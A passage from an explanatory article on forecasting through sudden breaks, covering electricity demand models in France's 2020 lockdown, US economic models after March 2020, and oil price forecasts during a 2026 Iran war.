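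The GAM overpredicted because its coefficients reflected a weekly pattern of work that had ended. For each day of the week, it has a separate constant and a separate coefficient on the previous day's demand. For Mondays, these reproduce the usual rise in demand from Sunday to a working day. During lockdown, demand on every day was much like a Saturday's, but the model kept adding the usual rise. When the researchers re-estimated the coefficients on lockdown data, those for working days fell, Monday's most of all, and Saturday's rose sharply. The model's inputs included the lower demand of the previous day and week, but its old coefficients pulled the forecast back up, much like the outdated mean in the first section's autoregression.

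The researchers also tested ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts a series from its own recent values and errors. Its MAPE rose from 4.10% before lockdown to 5.44% in the first month, while its RMSE fell from 3,341 to 3,248 megawatts (MW). Demand was lower in lockdown than in the preceding winter, so errors of similar size were larger as percentages. For the same reason, MAPE exaggerates the increase in the GAM's error, which was 3.5-fold by MAPE and 2.7-fold by RMSE.

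All the methods used observed temperatures, but a real forecaster would have had only a weather forecast, so errors in practice would have been somewhat larger. Using observed temperatures keeps the comparison between methods fair and lets others reproduce it with open data.

### Adapting the model, with and without the date

One group of remedies keeps the GAM's curves and rescales them. Each effect and the constant get a multiplier, so there are ten numbers to update. A few days of data can help estimate ten numbers, but not all the coefficients that make up the curves.

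The simplest way to update the multipliers is exponential forgetting. Each day the forecaster refits them by least squares, giving an observation k days old the weight e^(−μk), so a larger μ gives less weight to older observations. The researchers chose μ by its performance in the 12 months before September 2019. That was an ordinary period, which probably favoured a small μ. This method lowered the first month's MAPE only to 3.94%.

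A Kalman filter instead keeps a running estimate of each multiplier, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It assumes that the true multipliers drift a little from day to day. With a single multiplier on a constant input, the update after each observation is

new estimate = old estimate + K × forecast error, where K = P / (P + σ²)

Here P is the uncertainty of the estimate and σ² is the variance of the noise in demand. Each observation reduces P, and each day's assumed drift adds a little to it. If σ² is 1, P starts at 1 and there is no drift, then K is about 0.001 after 1,000 days. An error of 5,000 MW would then move the estimated level by only 5 MW, so after years of stable data the filter would barely adjust to new observations.

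Knowing the date of the lockdown solves this problem. On that date the researchers added a large amount to P, which treats the old estimates as unreliable. In the one-multiplier example, adding 1 to P raises K to about 1/2 for the next observation, after which K falls to 1/3 and then 1/4. The first 5,000 MW error therefore moves the level by about 2,500 MW.

The static version of the filter, which assumes no drift, had a MAPE of 4.81% in the first month without the date and 2.79% with it. The dynamic version, which allows some drift every day, had a MAPE of 3.66% without the date and 2.73% with it. Each pair of filters differs only in the date, so these comparisons are the study's cleanest measure of how much event information helped. Including the date reduced the dynamic filter's error by 0.93 percentage points in the first month and by 0.27 points in the next period, when the filter without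 the date had mostly caught up.

The date does not indicate the size of the change, or even its direction. It makes the filter adjust faster after errors, but it cannot improve the forecast made before the first error is observed. The test also involves a little hindsight, because the researchers chose 16 March after seeing that demand had moved before the lockdown officially started.

Fine-tuning, another remedy, also adjusts the shape of the curves. It moves the coefficients learned before lockdown in 50 to 100 small steps towards values that fit the lockdown data better. Taking so few steps keeps the model close to its old form, which matters when there are only a few days of data to learn from. The MAPE was 2.78% in the first month, almost the same as for the Kalman filter with the date. Fine-tuning also depends on knowing the date, because someone has to decide where the lockdown data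 begin.

### Borrowing from Italy

Italy locked down on 9 March, a week before France. The researchers fitted a similar GAM to Italian demand, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They then scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French coefficients. This gave them the direction and size of the correction before any French lockdown data existed.

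On 16 and 17 March, the forecasts with the Italian correction had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the standard GAM and 2,674 MW for the dynamic Kalman filter with the date. Two days of one event are limited evidence, but this is when information from Italy should help most.

The advantage did not last, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand in the second month and the correction applied that recovery to the French forecasts. From 16 April, the Italian-corrected model had a MAPE of 6.09%, nearly twice that of the uncorrected GAM. Fine-tuning the Italian-corrected model on French data fixed this problem but removed most of the correction's benefit. Over the first month, the fine-tuned model had a MAPE of 2.81%, against 2.78% for fine-tuning without the Italian correction.

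### A mixture with a Saturday model

The last remedy combines all the forecasts in a weighted average. After each observation, an algorithm called ML-Poly gives more weight to the models that would have improved the average in the past. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the average lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. If the models forecast 52 and 53 gigawatts (GW) and demand is 50 GW, the average will be too high whatever the weights.

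In the first weeks of lockdown, nearly all the models overpredicted demand, so the researchers added a version of the GAM that treats every day as a Saturday. On its own, this was the worst method in the first month, with a MAPE of 6.09%, but its forecasts were too low and so offset the other models' errors in the mixture. For example, if demand were 50 and the other models' combined forecast were 52, adding a forecast of 46 with a weight of one third would bring the mixture to 50. Including the Saturday model cut the mixture's MAPE from 3.01% to 2.54%, the best result of the month. In the following period, when the other models had adapted, including it raised the mixture's MAPE slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%.

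The table gives the MAPE, with the RMSE in MW in brackets.

| Method | Event information | Before lockdown | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | none | 4.10% (3,341) | 5.44% (3,248) | 5.59% (3,135) |
| GAM | none | 1.39% (1,085) | 4.83% (2,961) | 3.12% (1,753) |
| GAM, with ARIMA applied to its errors | none | 1.34% (1,050) | 4.28% (2,654) | 2.65% (1,464) |
| Exponential forgetting | none | 1.26% (982) | 3.94% (2,521) | 1.97% (1,029) |
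| Static Kalman filter | none | 1.38% (1,077) | 4.81% (2,923) | 2.85% (1,588) |
| Static Kalman filter | date | – | 2.79% (1,954) | 1.59% (855) |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | none | 1.26% (979) | 3.66% (2,351) | 1.89% (1,002) |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | date | – | 2.73% (1,902) | 1.62% (854) |
| Fine-tuning | date | – | 2.78% (1,917) | 1.80% (938) |
| Italian correction | Italian data | – | 4.11% (2,364) | 6.09% (2,713) |
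| Italian correction, then fine-tuning | Italian data, date | – | 2.81% (1,912) | 1.72% (905) |
| Every day a Saturday | type of day | 8.33% (6,425) | 6.09% (3,970) | 8.40% (4,616) |
| Mixture without the Saturday model | date, Italian data | 1.28% (1,005) | 3.01% (2,014) | 1.44% (745) |
| Mixture with the Saturday model | all of these | 1.28% (1,005) | 2.54% (1,636) | 1.49% (766) |

The Saturday model also relies partly on hindsight, since the researchers added it after plotting the daily pattern of demand in lockdown. But a forecaster could have had the idea early on, because closing offices and shops makes a weekday more like a weekend, and an earlier study of the same lockdown had already treated its days as non-working days.

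### Measuring how severe a lockdown is

A date or a label treats all lockdowns alike, although the rules were less strict when France locked down again in November 2020. The grid operator RTE (2021) put that month's demand, corrected for the weather, only 2.5% below that of November 2019, and part of this drop was left over from the spring. A model that had learned the effect of a lockdown from the one in March would have forecast far too large a fall.

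Mobility data, which track people's movements through their phones, offer a measure of severity. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, added indices published by Google and Apple to a neural network that forecast demand a day ahead in 12 regions of Europe and the United States. They tested four versions on the first half of May 2020. For France, the MAPE was:

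- 22.71% for a network trained on 2018 and 2019
- 8.31% for the same design trained only on 15 February to 30 April 2020
- 5.93% for a network trained on those same weeks with mobility data
- 4.1% for a network that also shared its early layers with networks for similar regions

Comparing the second and third versions shows the effect of the mobility data, which lowered the error in all 12 regions. However, the network without mobility data was a weak baseline. It had only eleven weeks of training data, and in seven of the regions it did worse than the network trained only on data from before the pandemic. EDF's dynamic Kalman filter, whose only information about the lockdown was a date, had a MAPE of 1.62% over a period that includes the same two weeks. The comparison is not quite fair, because the EDF researchers used observed temperatures and Chen and colleagues used weather forecasts.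 Even so, these results are weak evidence that a good adaptive model needed mobility data.

Chen and colleagues also assumed that a forecaster would have the current day's mobility data when forecasting the next day. But Antoniadis, Gaucher and Goude (2021) note in *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* that Google published its mobility index with a delay of a little under a week, so they used older values. They also used the Oxford Government Response Tracker, an index of how strict a country's measures are, and assumed that its next-day value was known, since governments announce measures a few days ahead.

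Their method left the GAM unchanged and trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict its errors. They retrained the forest every day of the pandemic. From 16 March to 11 May, the GAM's MAPE was 4.82%, and the random forest's corrections halved it to 2.41%. Combining forecasts for the 12 regions of mainland France lowered it to 2.08%. Antoniadis and colleagues did not report a version without the two indices, so their share of this improvement is unknown. The indices became more important to the forecasts as the weeks passed. At the start of lockdown, the random forest had almost no examples from which to learn how mobility or policy related to demand, and by the time it had them, recent demand already contained much of the same information.

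### The 2022 energy crisis

French demand fell again two years later, after the government asked the public to save energy because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies and many French nuclear plants were offline. In *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) estimated that demand from October 2022 to the end of February 2023 was 10.6% below the level expected from the temperature and calendar. Demand fell gradually over about five weeks, with no single start date, before settling at its lower level.

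The team used data from the mobile network operator Orange to build a work index, which counts people who regularly spend the day in an area without staying overnight. They compared forecasts for September 2022 to February 2023 with and without the Orange data.

| Method | MAPE without mobility | MAPE with mobility |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Static Kalman filter | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Dynamic Kalman filter | 1.9% | 1.7% |
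| Mixture of models | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Adapting to recent errors reduced the GAM's forecast error by 1.6 percentage points, and using mobility data reduced it by 0.2. In models that already adapted, mobility data reduced the error by another 0.2 points, or about a tenth. That reduction would be valuable to a power company if the data were available in time, but the mobility index takes a few days to prepare, and the team did not measure how much of the gain would remain after this delay.

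A more adaptive model has since matched that gain. In *Forecasting time series with constraints*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025) let each effect in an additive model grow or shrink smoothly over time and re-estimated these changes as new data arrived. Their method had a MAPE of 1.5% on the same test without mobility data, compared with 1.6% for the earlier mixture, which used mobility data. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

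The team did use knowledge of a past event in one respect. Methods like theirs need a setting for how quickly the model may adapt when demand shifts. Forecasters usually choose such settings on the most recent data, but the team chose theirs on April and May 2020 because that period also contained a break in demand. Data from the lockdown thus helped to forecast a crisis with an entirely different cause.

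### Adapting at several speeds

In May 2026, Goude and two statisticians returned to the 2020 lockdown in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026), which directly compares adaptation with the use of event information. The paper forecasts average daily demand in France from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. Its method, MELO, starts with seven ordinary models trained on data up to 2018 and then left unchanged. It adds 16 corrected forecasts, each a weighted combination of the seven plus a constant. These corrections are fitted to recent data, and each discounts older data at a different rate. A version of the ML-Poly algorithm then combines all 23 forecasts.

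The constant corrects for errors that all the models share, as the Saturday model did in 2020. If all seven models are 3 GW too high, a corrected forecast can subtract 3 GW, which no weighted average of the seven could do. Because the corrections adapt at different speeds, the algorithm didn't need to be told the date of the lockdown. When the lockdown began, it quickly moved weight to the corrections with short memories, because they had the smallest errors. The best single correction during lockdown had a nominal memory of about 44 days, compared with about 1,000 days beforehand.

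The main alternative was TabICL, a pretrained model that predicts from a table of past examples. The researchers extended the table every day and ran TabICL with and without the Oxford policy index.

| Method | Event information | RMSE before lockdown (MW) | RMSE in lockdown (MW) | RMSE after lockdown (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | none | 670 | 2,944 | 687 |
| TabICL | policy index | 668 | 1,133 | 700 |
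| Mixture of the seven models | none | 691 | 2,453 | 907 |
| MELO | none | 623 | 1,086 | 579 |

Daily updates without the policy index cut TabICL's lockdown RMSE from 4,454 to 2,944 MW. The error was still large, presumably because a few weeks of lockdown data had little influence among eight years of other examples. Adding the index cut the lockdown RMSE by a further 1,811 MW but brought no improvement afterwards. MELO without the index did about as well in lockdown as TabICL with it, and the 47 MW difference is well within the margin of error. Over the whole test, however, MELO's error was lower by a statistically significant amount, at 656 MW compared with 723 MW for TabICL.

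The index may still have helped. When Wang and colleagues added forecasts made by TabICL with the index to MELO's inputs, the overall RMSE fell from 656 to 602 MW. They did not report the same test using TabICL without the index, so the gain could have come from TabICL itself. They also used observed temperatures, and they designed MELO six years after the lockdown, although they chose its settings using only data from before 2019.

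An RMSE over the whole lockdown also does not separately show performance in the first days, when MELO had no lockdown errors to learn from. The Italian correction had helped in those days in 2020, and adaptation could not have replaced it.

Recent models for French demand also use information about events to avoid adapting to temporary changes. In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026), a Kalman filter tracks the level of demand but skips its update on public holidays and on the working days between a holiday and a weekend. This keeps a holiday's effect from carrying over into the forecast for the next ordinary day.

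## US economic models after March 2020

An event can also harm forecasts made long after it, by entering the data used to estimate a model. EDF's demand model failed in lockdown because its coefficients were estimated from earlier data. Economists who re-estimated their models in the summer of 2020 had the opposite problem, because a few extraordinary months changed the coefficients. US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, to 14.7%, about a hundred times its usual monthly change. Anyone who estimates a model on US data that spans those months still has to decide how to treat them.

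### What a few extreme months do to a model

The most popular forecasting model in macroeconomics is the vector autoregression (VAR). It extends the autoregression of the first section to several series, so that each one depends on past values of all of them:

y_t = c + B₁y_{t−1} + … + B_p y_{t−p} + ε_t

Here y_t is a list of variables for month t, such as unemployment, consumption and prices. The term c is a list of constants, and each B is a table of coefficients. The shocks ε_t are the part of y_t that the past values did not predict. To forecast several months ahead, the forecaster feeds each month's forecast back into the equation.

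As Chen and Wang point out, the number of coefficients in a VAR grows with the square of the number of variables. A VAR with 16 variables and 12 monthly lags has 3,072 coefficients, not counting the constants. Economists therefore usually add a prior, which pulls the coefficients towards a simple default, such as each variable staying at its last value.

A single series is enough to show how extreme data distort the estimates. For a series measured as deviations from its mean, the least-squares estimate of r in a first-order autoregression is

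r = Σ y_{t−1}y_t / Σ y²_{t−1}

Suppose 300 ordinary months with a variance of 1 give an r of 0.8, so the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6. An average month is then followed by a month at 70 and a month at 35. The step from 70 to 35 adds 4,900 to the denominator of the estimate of r, while the 300 ordinary months together add only 300. The estimate falls to 0.52, close to the 0.5 that this step alone would give. The estimated standard deviation of the shocks rises to 4.1, which makes the forecast range for an ordinary month nearly seven times too wide.

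In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimated a monthly VAR with many coefficients for US employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, using data from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated March, April and May 2020 like any other months, the model's response to a rise in unemployment became explosive, growing instead of fading. The prior did little to prevent this because its strength was estimated from the data, and the extreme months greatly weakened it.

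*Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the resulting forecasts. With data up to April 2020, its standard 16-variable model forecast that payroll employment would fall in May at an annual rate of 136%, or about 11% in one month, and would keep falling at annual rates of 64% to 124% over the next few months. Employers instead added jobs in May. Forecasts from two models that allowed the size of shocks to vary were also wrong but much closer, with falls at annual rates of about 18% and 20%.

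### Scaling the shocks or leaving out the months

Lenza and Primiceri's remedy multiplies the shocks by a factor s_t, so the last term of the VAR becomes s_tε_t. The factor is 1 before March 2020. March, April and May each have their own factor, s̄₀, s̄₁ and s̄₂, and from then on it fades:

s_t = 1 + (s̄₂ − 1)ρ^(j−2), where j is the number of months since March 2020

Dividing each month's equation by s_t turns this back into an ordinary regression that gives each month a weight of 1/s_t². The estimated factors were around 17, 70 and 20 for March, April and May 2020, so April counted for about 1/4,900 as much as a normal month. In the single-series example, a factor of 35 for the last month brings the estimate of r back to 0.80.

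The only information about events that this method uses is the date of the jump in volatility. Lenza and Primiceri argue that models that estimate changing volatility from past data alone would handle a jump this large poorly if volatility had never before changed by more than a factor of two or three from one month to the next.

A simpler remedy is to leave the extreme months out of the estimation, which is equivalent to making their factors infinite. Lenza and Primiceri found that this gave coefficients very similar to those from their own method, but they objected to its forecast ranges. A point forecast depends on the coefficients and the latest data, while a forecast range also depends on the expected size of future shocks. Leaving out the pandemic months means assuming that the shocks of June 2020 will be about as large as those of June 2019.

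Under the method in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, with a May 2020 factor of 20 and ρ at 0.8, shocks would still be about five times their normal size in December 2020 and more than twice normal in May 2021. This gave much wider ranges for consumption than omitting the pandemic data did. But the data ended in May 2020, so the rate of fading came entirely from the prior assumption. The 2020 version of the paper stated that omission "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the abstract of the 2022 journal version states only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

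### Seventeen months of real-time forecasts

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, tested leaving pandemic data out when estimating a model. From April 2020 to August 2021 they published monthly forecasts from an 11-variable model whose coefficients they estimated only from data available in January 2020. They compared these with the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members can use any information and their own judgement.

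The model's first forecasts, made in April, were poor. It predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter and that unemployment would average 5.2%, but GDP fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. Professional forecasters came much closer on GDP. They had a week or two longer to gather information, and they knew that much of the country had been told to stay at home.

By May the model's data included April, and its forecasts became far too pessimistic. It predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021 and that unemployment would remain above 13%. GDP in fact returned to its late-2019 level, and unemployment fell below 6%. The model's coefficients were estimated without pandemic data, but the forecast still started from April's extreme values, and the coefficients reflected past recessions, in which such losses lasted. Leaving pandemic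 data out of the estimation could not correct for the extreme starting values, but it did prevent a larger error. The same model estimated on all the data forecast that GDP would fall by more than 40% by the end of 2020, about twice the fall forecast when pandemic data were left out.

From July 2020 the model's forecasts were about as good as the professionals', and its forecasts for GDP and industrial production were better. Its July forecast for unemployment was still too high, and both the model and the professionals failed to predict the rise in inflation in 2021. As far as this comparison can isolate it, the professionals' advantage from knowing about the event therefore lasted about one quarter, after which the economic data reflected most of what they knew.

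Schorfheide and Song also compared four ways of estimating the model for forecasts made in January and July 2021. The central forecasts were mostly similar, but the ranges were not:

| Estimation data | Width of forecast ranges |
|---|---|
| Data up to January 2020 | narrowest |
| All months except March to June 2020 | slightly wider |
| All months, treated alike | wider |
| All months, with Lenza and Primiceri's scaling | by far the widest |

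They considered the scaled model's range for GDP unreasonably wide, because the estimated factor faded too slowly, and recommended leaving out only the data from March to June 2020. However, they had too few forecasts for formal statistics, so they judged the ranges from charts. All the forecasts also concern the same recovery, and the wide ranges might have looked sensible if it had stalled.

*Pandemic Priors* presents another method, which gives each extreme month its own adjustment and uses a prior to control how much of that month's data the adjustment absorbs. If the adjustment absorbs everything, the effect is the same as omitting the month. In the paper's empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic months.

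### Models that expect occasional outliers

Carriero and colleagues wanted a model that could recognize extreme months without being given a date. They started from a stochastic volatility model, which lets the size of the shocks change every month but treats each change as permanent. A brief burst of large shocks therefore leads it to expect large shocks for years. To allow for brief bursts, they multiplied the shock to each variable by an outlier factor:

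o_t = 1 with probability 1 − p, or a number between 2 and 20 with probability p

The model estimates p and uses the data to identify which months were outliers. The version the team preferred for forecasting also allows frequent smaller outliers.

For payroll growth, the ordinary stochastic volatility model estimated the typical size of a shock at nearly 60 percentage points (annualized) in April 2020 and forecast that it would stay there. The preferred model estimated about 90 points but attributed most of this to a temporary increase, and its estimate of the lasting part never rose above about 12. Its forecast ranges were therefore narrower than the ordinary model's, though almost a year later they were still noticeably wider than before the pandemic.

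The team also tried treating extreme values as missing. This removes them from both the estimation and the starting point of the forecast, so it addresses the problem that Schorfheide and Song had in May 2020. The forecast ranges were usually even narrower, and much less realistic, because the model ignored the possibility of further outliers. From March 2020 to February 2021, it gave far lower probabilities to what actually happened than the ordinary stochastic volatility model, with a total log score about 950 points lower. The models with outlier factors scored best, but almost all of their advantage over the ordinary model came from March to June 2020.

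A score dominated by four months of one event is a poor guide to routine use, so the team also tested forecasts from 1975 to 2017. Point forecasts from the preferred model were about as accurate as those from the ordinary stochastic volatility model. Its probability forecasts were similar at short horizons, but their CRPS was 2 to 6% lower at 12 months and up to 15% lower at 24 months. The gains were larger at longer horizons because the ordinary model projects every temporary burst of volatility far into the future.

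### Errors borrowed from the financial crisis

Scaling and omission limit the damage from extreme data but add no information about how a recovery will go. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, looked for that information in the recession of 2008–2009. Their models forecast quarterly GDP from monthly indicators, using the data available at the end of April 2020, which included indicators up to March but not first-quarter GDP.

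Most models based on industrial production estimated that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of about 1.5% in the first quarter. The first official figure was −4.8%. Models based on employment showed no fall, because employment had dropped by only 0.5% in March, while industrial production had dropped by more than 5%.

The team then ran the same models on data up to September 2008 and recorded their errors for the third quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2013. The models had generally underestimated the depth of that recession and overestimated the speed of the recovery. Correcting the 2020 forecasts by similar amounts, a form of intercept correction, worked best of the methods the team tried. The correction brought the first-quarter estimates closer to the official figure. The corrected forecasts for the following quarters, up to the end of 2022, showed a much slower recovery and lasting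 damage to growth.

That slow recovery did not happen. GDP regained its late-2019 level in 2021, as nearly all the uncorrected models based on industrial production had forecast. Their timing was partly luck, since they had not predicted the depth of the collapse. The forecast for the second quarter of 2020 certainly needed to be lower, but a correction that helped at the shortest horizon probably made the forecasts for 2021 worse. The team had acknowledged that the two recessions differed, with less financial stress in 2020 and a faster and stronger policy response. Those differences mattered more for the recovery than for the initial fall.

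### Foundation models during and after the shock

A time-series foundation model has no coefficients fitted to the affected series, but its input still includes that series' extreme values. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested three families of these models on the New Zealand economy. The models forecast the annual growth of GDP and three broad sectors one quarter ahead, using only each series' own past values from 1999 onwards.

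The results for services show the general pattern. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Method | 2017–2019 | 2020–2022 | 2023 to third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.33 | 5.11 | 0.89 |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
| TimeGPT | 0.38 | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Moirai (base) | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

Every method became far less accurate in the pandemic. Moirai had the smallest errors throughout, but its error was still 15 times as large as before the pandemic. TimeGPT did somewhat better than the last-value forecast during the shock, but afterwards its error was more than twice that of the last-value forecast.

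Jetwiriyanon and colleagues found that the foundation models overshot just after the shock subsided. The forecasts continued the extreme movements in their input and took some quarters to settle, and their ranges stayed too wide. For this period, the researchers recommend a light correction based on recent errors.

Moirai's lead during the pandemic should be treated with caution. Working only from past growth, all the methods should have missed the first lockdown by similar amounts. Some later movements were more predictable because annual growth compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so a collapse in one quarter makes growth look unusually high four quarters later. A good model could anticipate this rise, but a last-value forecast could not. Leakage could also explain the lead, since the researchers acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the test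 series. The pandemic period covered only 12 quarters, and for services Moirai's advantage over the last-value forecast and ARIMA was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

### A gradual break in Airbnb's bookings

The pandemic also changed how some totals were divided, such as how much of Airbnb's fees came from bookings made shortly before a stay and how much from those made long in advance. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (Katz, 2026) forecasts such shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which covers sets of proportions that add up to one. The average of the distribution depends on its own past values and errors.

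After a transformation that keeps the shares valid, the model adds a term for the break to the level around which they move:

Δ × w_t × v

The direction v determines which shares gain and which lose, Δ is the size of the change, and w_t rises from 0 before the break towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. The forecaster supplies the last period before the break, and the model estimates the size, direction and speed of the change. The underlying curve takes about 15 periods to go from 10% to 90% of the full change when the speed parameter is 0.3, and about 1.5 periods when it is 3.

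Katz compared this gradual-break model with a simpler one that handled the break through fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for particular periods. For booking lead times in four world regions, their point forecasts were similarly accurate. But the ranges that should have contained 80% of outcomes contained 79.6% with the gradual break and only 66.1% with the fixed effects. Modelling the course of the event therefore mainly improved the estimates of uncertainty.

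This advantage depended on the shape of the break. Lead times had moved in one direction and stayed there, but the lengths of guests' stays changed and then partly returned to their earlier pattern. For lengths of stay, the ranges contained 85.7% of outcomes with the gradual break and 83.0% with the fixed effects, and the second figure was slightly closer to the target. The fixed effects also gave better point forecasts in the region where the reversal was strongest, because the gradual break follows an S-shaped curve that cannot change direction.

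## Oil price forecasts in the 2026 Iran war

A forecaster who knows the date of a break, as in the Airbnb models, still has to estimate how large the change will be and how long it will last. The 2026 Iran war was not announced in advance and had no close precedent. Forecasters knew about the war once it had begun, but over the following months the main official oil price forecasts were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low.

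The forecasts came from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US energy department, which publishes a monthly outlook. They are for the spot price (the price for prompt delivery) of Brent, a North Sea crude oil that serves as a world benchmark.

### The war and the price of oil

Military action began on 28 February 2026 and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Nearly 20% of the world's oil supply had passed through the strait. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) explained in March that most tankers stayed away because Iran might attack them and insurers had cancelled their cover, not because anything physically blocked the strait. With no way to export their oil and little room to store it, producers around the Gulf had to stop pumping much of it.

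| Month of 2026 | Average Brent price | Main developments |
|---|---|---|
| January | $67 | Growing tension between the United States and Iran |
| February | $71 | War begins on the 28th |
| March | $103 | Strait effectively closed |
| April | $117 | US announces a ceasefire, but the strait stays closed |
| May | $107 | Reports of an agreement between the United States and Iran |
| June | $85 | The two countries sign a memorandum on the 18th to end the war and open the strait |
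| July | $84 | Low of $69 on the 2nd, then new attacks on tankers |
| August | $91 | Severe limits on traffic through the strait |
| September | $114 | Attacks halt a Saudi pipeline that bypasses the strait |
| October | $124 | Further attacks on tankers, including in the Black Sea |

The daily price swung more widely than the monthly averages. It reached $138 on 7 April and $131 on 15 September. In November, EIA reported that the price had fallen below $100 on the 4th.

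### The no-change forecast and the futures curve

The usual benchmark for oil price forecasts is the no-change forecast, which is the same as the last-value forecast in the first section. *What do we learn from the price of crude oil futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) compared it with forecasts based on the prices of futures, which are contracts to buy oil at a fixed price on a later date. Many central banks and businesses use these prices, known as the futures curve, to forecast the spot price. The paper found that the futures-based forecasts tended to have a larger mean squared error than the no-change forecast.

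A forecast that the oil price will stay the same is hard to beat, partly because people can store oil. If traders were confident that the price would rise from $70 to $90 next month, they would buy oil now and store it, raising today's price until most of the expected gain was gone. Today's price therefore reflects much of what traders know about the future, including what they have read in the news.

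Storage cannot offset an expected fall in price, such as from $120 to $90, because nobody can bring next year's oil forward to sell it today. A refinery that needs oil this week will pay extra for it, and futures for later delivery can stay well below the spot price. This premium for having oil at hand varies with the fear of a shortage, which makes futures an imperfect forecast. Alquist and Kilian used this variation to explain the poor record of futures.

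The spring of 2026 was an extreme example. EIA reported in May that the spot price in early April was at one point nearly $30 above the price of futures for June delivery. If the gap was that wide on 7 April, the futures price was about $108. Brent averaged $85 in June, so the futures were about $23 too high and a no-change forecast from that day's spot price was $53 too high. Earlier or later days would have given different results, and one contract does not outweigh the evidence from decades of prices.

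### Ten outlooks for the same year

EIA's forecasts depended heavily on how long it assumed the disruption would last. The table gives each outlook's assumption and its forecast average price for the later quarters of 2026.

| Outlook | Assumption about the disruption | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | none | $56 | $55 | $53 |
| 10 February | none, with stable Iranian output | $57 | $55 | $54 |
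| 10 March | lost output peaks in early April | $91 | under $80 | $70 |
| 7 April | war ends by the end of April | $115 | about $100 | $88 |
| 12 May | strait stays closed until late May | about $110 | about $100 | $89 |
| 9 June | shipments resume in the third quarter | – | $101 | $89 |
| 7 July | strait reopens under the June memorandum | – | $74 | $70 |
| 11 August | severe limits last through August | – | $85 | about $79 |
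| 9 September | disruption eases gradually | – | about $89 | $91 |
| 6 October | exports stay limited to the end of the year | – | – | $105 |
| **Outcome** | | **$103** | **$96** | **about $108** |

Some of these figures are calculated from others. For example, the April and May forecasts for the third quarter were found by subtracting the other quarters from the forecast for the whole year. Commersant's *Brent spot prices dropped to 69 per barrel in 2025* (2026) gives the February figures by quarter.

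The outcome for the fourth quarter is provisional because it combines the October average of $124 with EIA's November forecast of around $100 for the last two months of the year.

The next table compares errors by horizon, the time from each outlook to the middle of the quarter it forecasts. The no-change forecast is the average price in the last full month before the outlook. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

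| Approximate horizon | Outlook and quarter forecast | EIA error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | January, for the 1st quarter | +$22 | +$18 |
| 1 month | April, for the 2nd | −$12 | $0 |
| 1 month | July, for the 3rd | +$22 | +$11 |
| 1 month | October, for the 4th | +$3 | −$6 |
| 3 months | February, for the 2nd | +$46 | +$36 |
| 3 months | May, for the 3rd | −$4 | −$21 |
| 3 months | August, for the 4th | +$29 | +$24 |
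| 6 months | February, for the 3rd | +$41 | +$29 |
| 6 months | May, for the 4th | +$19 | −$9 |
| 9 months | February, for the 4th | +$54 | +$41 |

In the six comparisons made after the war began, the mean absolute error was about $15 for the EIA forecasts and $12 for the no-change forecasts. If Brent averages $80 in November and December instead of $100, the ranking reverses, with errors of about $12 for EIA and $14 for no-change. The six comparisons also cover only one war and three outcomes, so they cannot establish which method is better.

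### The error made before the war

EIA completed its February outlook on 5 February, about three weeks before the war. It mentioned that a conflict affecting the Strait of Hormuz could reduce oil exports, but assumed that Iranian production would remain stable. The world was producing more oil than it used, and EIA expected the surplus to push prices down. EIA had based its January outlook on the same surplus.

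EIA's February forecast for the second quarter was $46 too low. Giving some weight to the risk of war would have reduced the error only slightly. If EIA had put the chance of a closure at 10% and expected a closure to add $50 to the price, its probability-weighted forecast would have been $62 instead of $57, which was still $41 too low.

The no-change forecast missed by $36, $10 less than EIA's, because it did not predict a fall in price. Without the war, Brent might well have fallen to $57, so the smaller error does not show that EIA had misjudged the surplus. Rating forecasters only on years with a war would favour anyone who always predicts high prices, which is the forecaster's dilemma described earlier.

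### What news of the war was worth

EIA knew about the war by its March outlook, which improved its near-term forecasts much more than its longer-term ones. Its second-quarter forecast rose from $57 to $91, reducing the error from $46 to $12. Its fourth-quarter forecast rose from $54 to $70, reducing the error only from $54 to about $38. EIA knew that the strait had closed but assumed that it would soon begin to reopen.

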